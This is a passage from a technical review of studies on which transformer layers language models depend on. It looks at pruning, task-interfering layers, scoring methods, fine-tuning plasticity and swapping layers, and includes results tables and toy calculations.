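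BoolQ and MMLU account for the whole gap between the means of 67.49 and 63.18. Both did well only when the calibration data included some of their own questions. Hinostroza and colleagues do not determine why. The answer format may be part of the reason, because researchers usually score MMLU by the probability of a letter and BoolQ by the probability of "yes" or "no", whereas on most of the other benchmarks they compare the probabilities of written-out answers. If so, certain layers might matter for BoolQ and MMLU because they turn an answer into the right letter or word, rather than because they help find the answer.

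The ranking from C4 web text did badly everywhere. MMLU accuracy was close to chance, and BoolQ accuracy was lower than a model would get by always giving the more common answer. This ranking favours layers that help predict the last word of a text, and these may not be the layers that help a model choose between answers.

### The task and the way of scoring it

GSM8K and MMLU cover different subjects, and the model usually has to write out a solution for GSM8K but not for MMLU. So we can't tell from comparing them whether the deeper layers matter for mathematics or for writing out a solution.

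To separate the effect of the task from the effect of the measure, Song and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and scored the same benchmark, MMLU, in three ways. Two methods were likelihood-based, which means they compared the probabilities the model gave to fixed answers or continuations. Only the earliest layers seemed to matter much under these methods. The third was generation-based, so the model had to write text until it reached its final answer. Under this method, removing middle and deeper layers also caused substantial drops in score. The paper shows the drops in graphs without stating their size.

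The two kinds of scoring can disagree. Suppose B is the correct answer and, after losing a layer, the model gives B a probability of 0.3, each of the other three letters 0.1, and some irrelevant word 0.4. Likelihood-based scoring compares only the four letters, so it marks the answer correct. If the model has to write out its answer, it writes the irrelevant word and gets no credit, even though B is still more probable than the other letters.

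Longer answers also give the model more chances to make a mistake. If it gets each token right with a probability of 0.999 and can't recover from a mistake, it completes a 100-token solution correctly about 90 percent of the time. At 0.99 per token, that falls to about 37 percent. Removing a layer could therefore ruin long solutions just by making every token slightly less reliable, without affecting any particular reasoning skill. Real models can sometimes correct a mistake, so this calculation exaggerates the effect.

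However, the deeper layers aren't always indispensable when a model has to write its answers. In *TELL-TALE*, Naim, Sharma and colleagues (2025) also tested Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU this way. They removed nine layers, all between the 19th and the 31st of 32, and accuracy remained at 54.9 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the drops Song and colleagues saw after removing single layers. Naim and colleagues used a version of the model tuned to follow instructions, told it to reply with only the letter, and allowed it one token. They also selected the nine layers to preserve MMLU accuracy. The prompt and the length of the answer may matter as much as whether the model has to write.

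Song and colleagues' results on mathematics are consistent with this. On MathQA, which they scored by likelihood, removing one layer of Llama 3.1 8B lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 6 points, though removing middle layers also caused losses. On GSM8K, where Qwen3 8B had to write out its reasoning, removing the most critical layers lowered accuracy by more than 50 points, whether the prompt contained one worked example or four. The two tests use different questions and models, so the scoring method may not explain the whole difference.

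### Where the layers for mathematics are

In their summary, Song and colleagues say that knowledge and retrieval depend on shallow layers and that reasoning relies heavily on deeper ones. Their experiments only partly support this. For GSM8K in Qwen3 8B, they name layers 6, 23 and 35 as critical. Layer 6 is in the first fifth of the network. Layer 35 is the last layer, which feeds the output directly, and its importance often has nothing to do with reasoning.

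The results for Llama 3.1 8B contradict the summary more clearly. Song and colleagues tested the ordinary model and a distilled version trained to imitate the reasoning of a stronger model from DeepSeek. In both, removing shallow or middle layers lowered GSM8K scores the most, by 60 points or more. The deeper layers seemed to have a smaller, stabilizing role.

They also looked for the layers in which distillation had improved the model. In one layer at a time, they replaced the distilled model's weight matrix for the output of the attention sublayer with the matrix from the ordinary model. This lowered GSM8K accuracy by up to 6 points in the early and middle layers and had little effect in the later ones. At least for this matrix, the gains in mathematics were not concentrated in the deepest layers.

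The evidence on retrieval is clearer but narrower. In one test, models had to find the value that belonged to a given key. Removing one of the first few layers of Llama 3.1 8B lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, while removing any later layer had little effect. The original LLaMA 7B also had noticeable drops at layers 8 and 10, so the location of a skill can differ between models of the same family. Song and colleagues traced part of these drops to individual attention heads, each accounting for up to 5 points.

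A difference in scoring also weakens the contrast between retrieval and reasoning. Song and colleagues scored retrieval and HellaSwag by likelihood but GSM8K by generation, and in their own MMLU results, likelihood scoring makes the later layers look dispensable. A fair comparison would score both kinds of task the same way, for instance by having the model write out the retrieved value.

### Layers whose removal improves a task

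Naim and colleagues looked for layers whose removal would improve a model's performance on a given task. Their method, TALE, is essentially the iterative accuracy ranking that Hinostroza and colleagues used, but it keeps removing layers until accuracy on a set of validation questions falls too far below that of the full model, rather than stopping after a fixed number. Naim and colleagues applied it to five models on nine benchmarks, and in most cases the models wrote their answers.

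The best shortened version beat the full model in nearly every case. For Llama 3.1 8B, without worked examples in the prompt, the accuracies in percent were:

| Task | Layers removed | First data split | Second data split |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 19, 20, 21, 29, 32 | 89.0 → 90.4 | 87.0 → 90.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 19, 20, 23, 27 | 79.4 → 80.6 | 75.9 → 78.6 |
| BoolQ | 21, 23, 28 | 85.4 → 85.9 | 85.0 → 86.2 |
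| MMLU | 21 | 48.8 → 53.8 | 54.9 → 59.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 19, 23, 28 | 72.9 → 73.8 | 72.2 → 75.3 |
| Winogrande | 23, 24, 26, 32 | 53.8 → 54.1 | 53.8 → 56.7 |
| BIG-Bench (true-or-false logic) | 14, 20, 22, 28, 29 | 77.2 → 85.6 | 75.2 → 83.6 |
| GSM8K-Hard | 3 | 39.0 → 59.0 | 15.1 → 37.1 |
| MATH500 | 11, 22 | 25.4 → 28.2 | 20.5 → 26.0 |

For MATH500, the result on the second split comes from removing only one layer. The largest gain came from removing layer 3 and is on GSM8K-Hard, a selection of the more complicated GSM8K problems. It would be surprising if the third layer of a language model really made it worse at arithmetic.

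More likely, the removal changed how the model writes its answers. When Naim and colleagues put eight worked examples in the prompt, the full model reached 60.7 percent on GSM8K-Hard, and no removal improved on that. The examples had already produced the gain that removing layer 3 produced when the prompt had no examples. The tests also cut off solutions after 200 tokens and required the final number in a particular format, so a model that wrote more briefly or followed the format more closely would score higher without being better at mathematics. The full model scored 39.0 percent on one split and 15.1 percent on the other, which suggests that scores on this test depend heavily on such details.

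Lucie 7B, a model tuned for conversation in French, is an even clearer case. It scored 13 percent on MMLU with all its layers and 54 percent with eight removed. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the full model probably often failed to answer with one of the four letters. Removing the layers probably got it to answer in the expected form.

Other gains are harder to explain this way. Llama 3.1 8B still improved from 82.4 to 87.6 percent on BoolQ with three layers removed under likelihood-based scoring, which doesn't depend on how the model writes. On the logic task from BIG-Bench, it improved from 70.0 to 83.6 percent even with worked examples.

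Fine-tuning the model for a task reduced the benefit of removing layers but did not always eliminate it. Removing one layer raised MMLU accuracy by 5.0 points before fine-tuning, while removing two layers raised it by only 0.6 points afterwards. On GSM8K, the gain shrank from 22 points to 8.

### Interference in models that read images

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, show similar effects. In *Do All Individual Layers Help?*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the weights of one attention sublayer at a time to zero, only in the part of the model that processes language. They left the sublayer's residual connection and the feed-forward sublayer in place. Zeroing the attention weights in the right layer of LLaVA-Next, a 32-layer model, improved its performance by more than 5 percent on 54.1 percent of the tasks in MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions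 with images. For the smaller Qwen2-VL, the figure was 75.6 percent of tasks.

Liu and colleagues call these layers task-interfering. They found the effect only in attention. Disabling the feed-forward sublayer in an early layer or the last layer ruined performance on all tasks, and disabling it in a middle layer brought no significant gain.

They suspect that each layer learns a compromise between the many tasks in the training data, which helps on average but can hurt performance on a particular task. Naim and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on a single task, predicting the values of linear functions from examples, and some of its layers still made the predictions worse. This suggests that compromise between tasks isn't the only explanation.

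Naim and colleagues looked for another explanation by using a trained classifier to estimate how much information each layer's vectors contain about the right answer. This information dropped sharply in many layers, and TALE removed some of them. But removing all the layers with a drop led to very poor performance. Apparently, a layer can make the answer harder to extract at that point and still compute something that later layers depend on.

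### Could the gains be luck?

Anyone who disables each of 32 layers in turn and reports the best result will find an improvement even if no layer is harmful. Suppose that disabling a layer changes 10 percent of a model's answers on 500 questions, with half the changes for the better and half for the worse on average. The measured gain for one layer then has a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points. If the layers' results are independent, the best of the 32 will show a gain of about 3 points by chance.

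Luck matters much more with fewer questions. The MMMU validation set has 30 questions per subject. If disabling a layer changes three answers, and each is as likely to improve as to get worse, there is a one in eight chance that all three improve, which would raise the score by 10 points. This would almost certainly happen for at least one of 32 layers. The high share of tasks with an interfering layer therefore proves little, and researchers have to test the chosen layer on questions they didn't use to choose it.

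Liu and colleagues did so. For each task, they chose a layer using only 10, 15 or 20 questions and then measured accuracy on the others. The average change over the selected tasks, in percentage points, was:

| Model | Number of tasks | 10 questions | 15 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next, 8B | 10 | +3.9 | +5.4 | +2.7 |
| Qwen2-VL, 2B | 10 | +1.7 | +1.4 | −0.3 |
| InternVL2, 26B | 8 | +3.2 | +2.4 | – |

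Some of the improvement remains on new questions, mainly in LLaVA-Next. But the gains were smallest with 20 questions, even though more questions should lead to a better choice of layer.

The most impressive individual results come from very few answers. Qwen2-VL gained 16.6 points on questions about maps when 15 questions were used to choose the layer. The spacing of the reported scores suggests that this is 7 more correct answers out of 42. With 10 questions for choosing the layer, the gain was 2.4 points, and with 20 there was none. LLaVA-Next's best result, a gain of 10.4 points in physical geography, seems to be 3 more correct answers out of 29.

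Liu and colleagues also focused on tasks where the models did poorly, and they point out that some tasks have no interfering layer. Across all six categories of the MMStar benchmark, LLaVA-Next gained only 0.3 points on average, with large improvements in some categories and large losses in others. Their method can therefore help with some tasks, but applying it to every task would probably bring little overall benefit.

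When Liu and colleagues repeated the selection 50 times with different samples of questions, they kept finding layers in the same region of the network for a given task, and in different regions for different tasks. This suggests that the choice of layer isn't pure chance.

The results for language models rest on more data. Naim and colleagues used between 500 and 1,500 questions to choose the layers, and in the six cases they checked, 500 and 1,000 questions led to the same choice. Llama 3.1 8B improved on all nine tasks in both data splits. It gained about 5 points on MMLU and 8 on BIG-Bench in each split, but its gain on Winogrande was 2.8 points in one and 0.3 in the other. Naim and colleagues don't clearly state which questions they used to choose the best stopping point in each sequence of removals. If they used the test questions, the gains of a point or less may be luck. Repeating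 the test with five random seeds gave very similar scores, but this doesn't show how much the result depends on which questions are in the test.

Hinostroza and colleagues, who did keep the test questions separate, saw a noticeable improvement only on BoolQ. However, they always removed a quarter of the model, which may have been far more than the best amount to remove for a given task.

### Do similar tasks depend on the same layers?

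If interference reflects what a layer does, tasks that need similar skills should react similarly when it is disabled. Liu and colleagues described each task by a list of numbers, one per layer, which they call its task-layer interaction vector:

v(i) = accuracy with layer i disabled − accuracy of the full model

They calculated these profiles for nearly 100 tasks from six benchmarks and measured the distance between two tasks as 1 minus the correlation of their profiles. Two tasks that gain and lose accuracy at the same layers have a distance near 0, even if the effects are larger for one of them. They then grouped the tasks into seven clusters.

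One cluster contains arithmetic, algebra, geometry and mathematical word problems, as the hypothesis predicts. But most of these tasks come from one benchmark, MathVista, which sorts the same questions by problem type and again by required skill. Geometry problem solving and geometry reasoning therefore share many questions, and their profiles would be similar even if the hypothesis were false.

Other clusters are less coherent. One groups tasks about the emotions in an image with tasks about biology, maps, magnets and public health. Several subjects, including mathematics, psychology, economics and pharmacy, appear in two clusters. Profiles also differed considerably between models on the same task, so a layer that interferes with a task in one model may be useful for it in another.

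Liu and colleagues tested whether the pattern depended on how they disabled a layer. Setting all its attention weights to the same small value gave accuracies that correlated strongly with those from setting them to zero. But they correlated the accuracies rather than the changes caused by disabling a layer. Accuracy is higher on easy tasks than on hard ones whichever layer is disabled, so the accuracies would correlate strongly even if the two methods affected different layers.

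In language models, mathematics again seems to differ from other tasks. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral and Lucie, at least one of the layers whose removal most improved performance on GSM8K-Hard was in the first half of the network, while knowledge and common-sense tasks mostly benefited from removing later layers. In Lucie, layer 12 was the best one to remove for both GSM8K-Hard and MATH500, but in Llama 3.1 8B the two tasks had no such layer in common.

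Naim and colleagues also tested whether related tasks can share a shortened model. For each of four common-sense and science benchmarks, they had found a large set of layers they could remove from Llama 3.1 8B while keeping its accuracy about the same. Layers 19, 22, 23 and 27 appeared in at least three of these sets, so they removed just those four. Accuracy changed by less than a percentage point on the two ARC benchmarks, but fell from 54.2 to 50.6 percent on Winogrande and from 72.2 to 64.7 percent on CommonsenseQA.

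The result for CommonsenseQA is odd, because its own set already contained all four of these layers, plus layers 26 and 28. With all six removed, accuracy was 73.1 percent, so the model did better after losing two more layers. The same happened on the logic task from BIG-Bench. Removing five layers that its set shared with BoolQ's lowered accuracy by 8 points, although the model had matched its original accuracy with 11 layers removed, including those five. Layers 26 and 28 seem to do harm on CommonsenseQA only when the other four are missing, perhaps because they then receive vectors they can't process properly. Testing the removal of one layer at a time can't reveal such combinations, however many questions are used.

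## Do different tests of importance pick out the same layers?

Tests of importance often rank the same layers differently because they measure different properties. A layer can be important in any of these senses:

- The trained model needs it. Bypassing the layer tests this, and the rise in loss is its necessity.
- Training had to change it. Re-initialization tests this. The robust layers that Zhang and colleagues found work with their starting weights.
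- Fine-tuning changes it. The size of the change in its weights is its plasticity.
- No other layer could take its place. To test this, researchers overwrite the layer with a copy of another one, or make two layers change places.

These properties don't all pick out the same block, even in the toy network, whose blocks multiply by 3, 1.1 and 2. In this example, every block multiplied by 1.3 before training. The first four rows of the table show how far each intervention moves the output from the correct 6.6. The last row shows how strongly the output responds to a change in each block's factor. When gradient descent fine-tunes the network towards a slightly different output, it changes the factors in proportion to these numbers.

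| Test | First (× 3) | Second (× 1.1) | Third (× 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass the block | 4.4 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| Reset it to × 1.3 | 3.74 | 1.2 | 2.31 |
| Overwrite it with whichever other block fits best | 2.2 | 5.4 | 2.97 |
| Exchange it with another block | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Response to its factor | 2.2 | 6.0 | 3.3 |

The second block is the easiest to bypass or reset but the hardest to replace, and fine-tuning changes it most. Swapping two blocks has no effect, because multiplication gives the same result in any order.

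### Necessity and plasticity

Abbes and colleagues compared necessity and plasticity in 17 trained models. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA on tasks that included programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and multiple-choice questions, and calculated

plasticity(layer) = ‖ΔW‖

where ΔW is the correction that LoRA learned for the layer's weights, and ‖ΔW‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For each task, they ranked the layers by necessity and by plasticity and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A model's alignment is the average over the tasks.

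| Model | Alignment | Without the first layer | With full fine-tuning | First layer's share of necessity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | −0.25 | −0.16 | −0.27 | 89 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.45 | 94 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.23 | −0.16 | −0.21 | 61 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.30 | −0.24 | −0.25 | 60 |
| Qwen3 14B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.23 | 60 |
| Qwen3 32B | +0.07 | +0.10 | – | 60 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.74 | −0.69 | −0.76 | 32 |
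| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.48 | −0.43 | −0.64 | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.62 | −0.59 | −0.42 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.01 | +0.05 | – | 61 |
| Mamba 130M | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.11 | 30 |
| Mamba 370M | +0.22 | +0.20 | +0.35 | 29 |
| Mamba 790M | +0.25 | +0.26 | +0.41 | 9 |
| Mamba 2.8B | +0.28 | +0.29 | – | 7 |
| RWKV6 3B | +0.54 | – | +0.42 | – |
| Zamba2 2.7B | +0.05 | – | +0.05 | – |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | −0.02 | – | – | – |

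The first ten models are transformers. Those with up to 14 billion weights all have a negative alignment, so their most necessary layers tend to be the ones that fine-tuning changes least. In Qwen3 8B, for example, the first layer is by far the most necessary, while the largest updates are usually in the last six layers. The two largest transformers have an alignment near zero. They still depend heavily on the first layer, but fine-tuning also changes some of their early layers.

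The other models are mostly state-space models like Mamba, which keep a running summary of the text instead of using attention. RWKV is a recurrent network that works in a similar way, and Zamba2 combines Mamba blocks with attention. The four Mamba models and RWKV have positive alignment. In Mamba, necessity is high at both ends of the network and plasticity peaks in the middle, but the two profiles overlap enough to give a weak positive correlation. Falcon-Mamba is an exception, with an alignment just below zero.

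Negative alignment also fades before 32 billion weights. In Qwen3 14B it is only −0.06, although it is stronger with full fine-tuning.

### Is the pattern an artefact?

A transformer's first layer accounts for 62 percent of its necessity on average, so this layer alone might produce the negative correlation. Abbes and colleagues repeated the calculation without it, and the correlation stayed negative in all eight transformers up to 14B. This control is less demanding than it looks, because a rank correlation counts the first layer as just one rank, however large its necessity. In Qwen3 1.7B, the other 27 layers together account for only 6 percent of the necessity, so the correlation of −0.40 mostly compares layers that the model could do without one at a time.

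The pattern might also come from LoRA's restrictions on the weights. Abbes and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights in 13 of the models, and in each one the correlation had the same sign as with LoRA. The layer rankings from the two kinds of fine-tuning were almost identical in Qwen3 0.6B (a correlation of 0.96) but much less similar in Qwen3 14B (0.39).

Large weight matrices may receive large updates because of their size, but dividing each layer's update by the size of its weights did not change the overall pattern. Such checks are necessary because the same function can often be written with different weights. For example, if a layer's output passes straight into the next layer's multiplication, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's leaves the result unchanged. *Data Free Metrics Are Not Reparameterisation Invariant* reports that scores computed from the weights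 alone change under such rewriting and lose much of their ability to predict performance in random controls built around critical and robust layers.

A further control measured necessity and plasticity separately for attention and feed-forward sublayers. In Llama 3.1 8B the correlations were −0.58 for attention and −0.27 for feed-forward. In Qwen3 8B they were −0.07 and +0.15, so that model's negative alignment does not hold under this control. Abbes and colleagues base their conclusion on the Llama result.

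Zamba2 has both attention and state-space blocks, so the two can be compared within one model. Its nine attention blocks make up 17 percent of the layers and receive 36 percent of the LoRA updates, but account for only 10 percent of the necessity. This fits the contrast between transformers and state-space models, although it comes from one model and the shares are not corrected for block size.

Abbes and colleagues also correlated other scores with both measures. In transformers, layers with large gradients before fine-tuning tended to be necessary (+0.47) but not plastic (−0.66). Scores from TALE, the pruning method of Naim and colleagues, showed the opposite pattern, correlating negatively with necessity (−0.32) and positively with plasticity (+0.65). The negative correlation with necessity is surprising because TALE also removes layers and measures the damage. It would make sense if high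 scores marked the layers that TALE removes first, since these are mostly late layers.

### Curvature

One explanation for the negative alignment is that the loss is more sharply curved in some layers than in others. Consider a single weight θ, where the loss has slope g and curvature h, the rate at which the slope changes. If the loss follows a simple parabola, then

damage from setting the weight to zero ≈ −gθ + ½hθ²

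size of the change in fine-tuning ≈ |g| / h

Suppose two weights both equal 1, and the loss has a slope of 0.2 with respect to each. If the first has a curvature of 10, removing it raises the loss by 4.8, and fine-tuning moves it by 0.02. If the second has a curvature of 1, removing it raises the loss by 0.3, and fine-tuning moves it by 0.2. With higher curvature, therefore, removing a weight raises the loss more, and fine-tuning moves the weight less.

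Abbes and colleagues estimated how sharply the loss curves with respect to each layer's weights, using Fisher information, which here is the average squared size of the gradient. They compared two transformers with two Mamba models of similar size. Layers with high Fisher information tended to be more necessary in both types of model, but less plastic only in the transformers. The estimate ignores how weights interact and depends on their scale, so Abbes and colleagues treat it only as supporting evidence.

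Their theoretical argument is weaker than the measurements. It concerns a quantity δ, the share of necessity in the first half of the network plus the share of plasticity in the second half, minus 1. A positive δ means that the two concentrate at opposite ends. For a transformer with L layers, the lower bound is

δ ≥ τ − L(1 + β)^L / (κ + L(1 + β)^L)

Here β limits how strongly each layer's change can respond to its input, κ measures how much larger the first layer's change is than any other layer's, and τ is the share of plasticity in the second half of the network. With 32 layers, β = 0.1 and τ = 0.7, the bound is positive only if κ is above about 290. The proof also assumes one of the two things it is meant to explain, that plasticity is concentrated in late layers.

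Abbes and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to the first layer being the only one that receives the text directly. This could be tested by giving a transformer the original token vectors again at every layer. They predict that negative alignment should then no longer be inevitable, but list this as an open prediction.

### Fine-tuning only the plastic layers

A layer that changes a lot during fine-tuning is not necessarily a good layer to fine-tune. Abbes and colleagues compared using LoRA on only the layers that change most, which they call the most plastic, with using it on only the least plastic layers. They tested six transformers and varied the number of layers. Tuning the most plastic layers gave the better result in only 23 percent of comparisons for the Llama models and 29 percent for the Qwen models. The average differences were mostly small, but on five multiple-choice tests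 Llama 3.1 8B scored 47.1 percent with the most plastic layers tuned and 54.9 percent with the least plastic.

The result also depends on the task and the score. Abbes and colleagues scored most tasks by loss or perplexity. The most plastic layers did better in nine of ten transformers on questions about long documents, but in only three of ten on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. When they chose layers by necessity instead, the counts were two of ten on the long-document questions and nine of ten on SQuAD.

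Plasticity might matter more when a model learns two tasks in a row. If fine-tuning always changes the same few layers, the second task could overwrite what the first one added. To test this, Abbes and colleagues selected six layers by their plasticity on the first task, fine-tuned them on that task and then fine-tuned the same layers on the second. They measured

forgetting = perplexity on the first task after the second / perplexity on the first task before the second

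In the transformers, forgetting averaged 3.24 with the most plastic layers and 2.33 with the least plastic ones. In the state-space models, the averages were 2.11 and 2.00, a difference that is not statistically significant. Abbes and colleagues conclude that late layers are a bottleneck in transformers, where successive tasks interfere.

However, the most plastic layers also learned the first task better, reaching an average perplexity of 1.71, compared with 2.00 for the least plastic, so they had more to forget. Abbes and colleagues argue that this 17 percent gap is too small to explain a 39 percent difference in forgetting. But much of that difference comes from the smallest transformer, Qwen3 0.6B, where forgetting was 6.83 with the most plastic layers and 2.67 with the least plastic. In the other four transformers, it averaged about 2.8 and 2.3. Multiplying each of those four models'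 average forgetting by its average perplexity before the second task gives a final perplexity of roughly 4.6 and 4.5, so they ended up about equally good at the first task with either set of layers.

The state-space models also varied widely around their average. In Mamba 370M, the most plastic layers forgot more (2.93 against 1.48), while in Mamba 2.8B they forgot less (2.68 against 3.45). Abbes and colleagues present the experiment as a probe of the mechanism and warn that longer task sequences or other fine-tuning settings could change the results.

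Another remedy for forgetting is elastic weight consolidation, which lets all layers change but penalizes changes to weights that were important for the earlier task. In Mamba 790M, it lowered median forgetting to 1.45, compared with 1.68 when only the least plastic layers were trained and 2.21 when only the most plastic were. In Qwen3 0.6B and Llama 3.2 3B, training only the least plastic layers worked better than elastic weight consolidation.

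### Replacing a layer and exchanging two

Layers that can be skipped with little harm cannot always be replaced with copies of one another. The middle layers of a transformer tolerate being skipped, but Emergence AI's *Exploring the Functional Roles of Transformer Layers* reports that giving several of them the weights of a single layer does more harm than skipping them. The toy network shows how this can happen. Skipping its second block changes the output from 6.6 to 6.0, while replacing that block with a copy of the first changes it to 18.

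Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared two tests of whether layers are equivalent. Replacement copies one layer's weights over another's, so one function runs twice and the other disappears. Interchange makes the two layers trade places, so both still run once. Each test measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence averaged over a set of prompts:

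interchange distance(i, j) = divergence(original model, model with i and j exchanged)

replacement distance(i, j) = the larger of divergence(original model, model with j copied over i) and divergence(original model, model with i copied over j)

Interchange distance never exceeded replacement distance in any model tested, but the gap varied. In Qwen3 8B, Garcia examined 102 pairs of layers at most three positions apart. Replacement distance was above 0.1 for all 102, but interchange distance was below 0.1 for 18. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacement distance was already below 0.05 for 27 of the 31 pairs of neighbours.

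Garcia then used each distance to choose layers for removal, preferring layers from pairs with a low distance. The table shows the percentage rise in perplexity on a short sample of Wikipedia text. Each figure for random removal comes from one set of layers.

| Model | Layers removed | Chosen by interchange | Chosen by replacement | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 1 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 6.6 |
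| Qwen3 8B | 3 | 10.2 | 48.1 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 45.4 | 116.5 | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 9.2 | 9.2 | 20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3 | 40.3 | 39.1 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 85.0 | 84.7 | 142.1 |

In Qwen3 8B, replacement distance picked worse layers to remove than the random choice. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacement and interchange distance mostly selected different layers but caused nearly the same damage, and with three layers removed both were only marginally better than the random choice. Iterative ranking by measured damage worked better in Llama, raising perplexity by 28.3 percent for three layers and 57.2 percent for five. The interchange figures for three and five layers of Qwen3 8B also depend on an added restriction that only layers between 15 and 21, counting from 0, could be removed. Without that restriction, removing three layers raised perplexity by 15.3 percent.

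It is not obvious why a test of order should reveal which layers a model can spare. Garcia argues that if two layers can trade places, neither depends much on the other's output, so their changes simply add up and the smaller one can go. But suppose the layers add the changes f and g. If the order makes no difference, then

g(x + f(x)) − g(x) = f(x + g(x)) − f(x)

This means only that each layer affects the other's contribution equally. The effect can still be large. In the toy network, the first two blocks can be swapped without changing the output, and both sides of the equation equal 0.2x, but bypassing the first block still does a lot of damage. Garcia does not claim a guarantee and relies on the pruning results.

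Even those results are mixed. Across pairs of neighbouring layers in Qwen3 8B, replacement distance predicted the damage from removing a layer better than interchange did, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.62. Yet the layers it ranked as safest to remove were poor choices for pruning. Pruning uses only the bottom of the ranking, so a score can be accurate for most layers and still pick the wrong ones to remove.

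Merging two layers can do much more damage than removing one of them, even when the layers are similar in effect. In GPT-2-medium, overwriting layer 4 with layer 5, or the reverse, changed the predictions less than for any other pair, with a replacement distance of 0.036. Removing layer 5 raised perplexity by 5.1 percent, but when Garcia merged the two layers by averaging their weights, perplexity rose by 677 percent. Apparently, the two layers do similar work with quite different weights, and a layer with the averaged weights can't do that work.

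The difference between replacement and interchange also grows during training. The Pythia models have published checkpoints from throughout training, including the random starting weights. In the model with 1.4 billion weights, the average gap between the two distances for neighbouring layers rose from 0.034 at the start to 0.403 at the end, though not steadily. The median gap at the end was only 0.067, so a few pairs account for much of the average. Training therefore makes some layers hard to replace, while many others remain nearly interchangeable with their neighbours.

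### The measure that guides the ranking

Even when bypassing is the only test, the ranking of layers depends on what researchers ask the shortened model to do. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy in Large Language Models*, the conference version of the comparison of search methods by Kim, Yun and colleagues, found that across three model families, the pattern of removed layers differed clearly depending on whether the goal was to preserve text prediction or answers to questions. For a given goal, the seven search algorithms tended to choose similar sets of layers. The shortened models with the lowest perplexity often did not have the best reasoning accuracy.

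The search method still matters. According to the preprint, the calibration setup has much more influence than the search on which layers are removed and on perplexity, but the two contribute about equally to differences in reasoning accuracy. Two similar sets of layers can still differ by one layer that a task depends on, which would also fit the large gain from iterative ranking on Qwen3 8B.

The conference version concludes that redundancy depends on the model and the objective together, and that there may be no universal ranking of layers. The weak correlation between the cosine score and accuracy loss supports this conclusion.

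### Does further training move the important layers?

Companies usually train a language model further after pretraining, so that it follows instructions or solves problems better. Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, asked whether this extra training changes which layers matter for mathematics. They studied four versions each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B: the base model, one tuned to follow instructions, one distilled from a stronger reasoning model, and one trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

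They set all the weights in one layer at a time to zero, which amounts to bypassing it, and had the models write out solutions to problems from GSM8K and MATH500. Layer 23 stood out in the Qwen models and layers 15 and 18 in the Llama models, counting from 0. Removing one of these layers typically lowered accuracy by 60 to 80 percent. The same layers stood out across the four versions and for problems of different difficulty.

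On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, the largest drops were 10 to 30 percent, and no layer stood out in the same way. Nepal and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning relies on specialized layers that form in pretraining, while recalling facts does not. But trivia answers are short, so answer length may explain part of the contrast. A fairer comparison would use a task that requires long answers but no mathematics.

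Their sample answers also hint at what the critical layers might do. One problem asks how many hours a girl needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. Without layer 23, a Qwen model chose the right steps but calculated 120 / 0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, a Llama model also planned the solution correctly but calculated 20 / 8 as 4 instead of 2.5. If these examples are typical, the layers may matter more for arithmetic than for reasoning. Sorting the wrong answers into calculation errors and planning errors could show whether they are typical.

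Nepal and colleagues also grouped the token vectors in each layer by similarity and compared the groups with those in the first layer. On mathematical text, the groups changed most around the critical layers. They call this analysis exploratory because it uses one long prompt made of 14 problems.

Song and colleagues concluded that distillation reshapes how a model relies on its depth. This can be consistent with the claim that the critical layers stay the same, because the experiments mostly tested different things. Nepal and colleagues removed whole layers from each version of the model to find which ones it depended on. Song and colleagues also removed layers, but they put weights from the ordinary model into the distilled one as well, which shows where distillation's changes are useful. Distillation can improve the computation in many early and middle layers while the model still depends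 on layers 15 and 18 as before.

The removal results are also compatible. In both studies, which examined Llama 3.1 8B and its distilled version, removing certain early or middle layers did the most damage. Neither result rules out smaller shifts in layer importance. Nepal and colleagues show that the largest drops in accuracy stay at the same layers, but they don't report a correlation between the full rankings, so the order of the less critical layers could have changed considerably.

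Different tests of importance also pick out different layers for a single skill in this one model. For mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, the critical layers after the first two are mainly 15 and 18, while Song and colleagues found the gains from distillation in early and middle layers. When Abbes and colleagues fine-tuned the model on GSM8K, the six layers that changed most were 25 to 29 and 31, not the ones the model needed most. Fine-tuning only those six gave a worse perplexity on the task (3.21) than fine-tuning only the six that changed least (2.79).

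### Would a second training run give the same ranking?

None of these studies trains the same language model several times from different random weights and compares the resulting layer rankings. Abbes and colleagues repeated parts of their fine-tuning experiments with three random seeds, but all runs of a given model started from the same pretrained weights. Some results were stable across seeds, such as the advantage of the most plastic layers on long documents in Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Others depended on the seed. In Llama 3.2 3B, the most plastic layers did better on two, five or six of seven tasks.

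The closest evidence from repeated training concerns image classifiers. Chatterji and colleagues found a similar pattern in ResNet18 when they changed how they chose its starting weights. Gavrikov and colleagues found only a few critical layers in common across fifty ResNet-50 models, but these models also differed in training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of chance.

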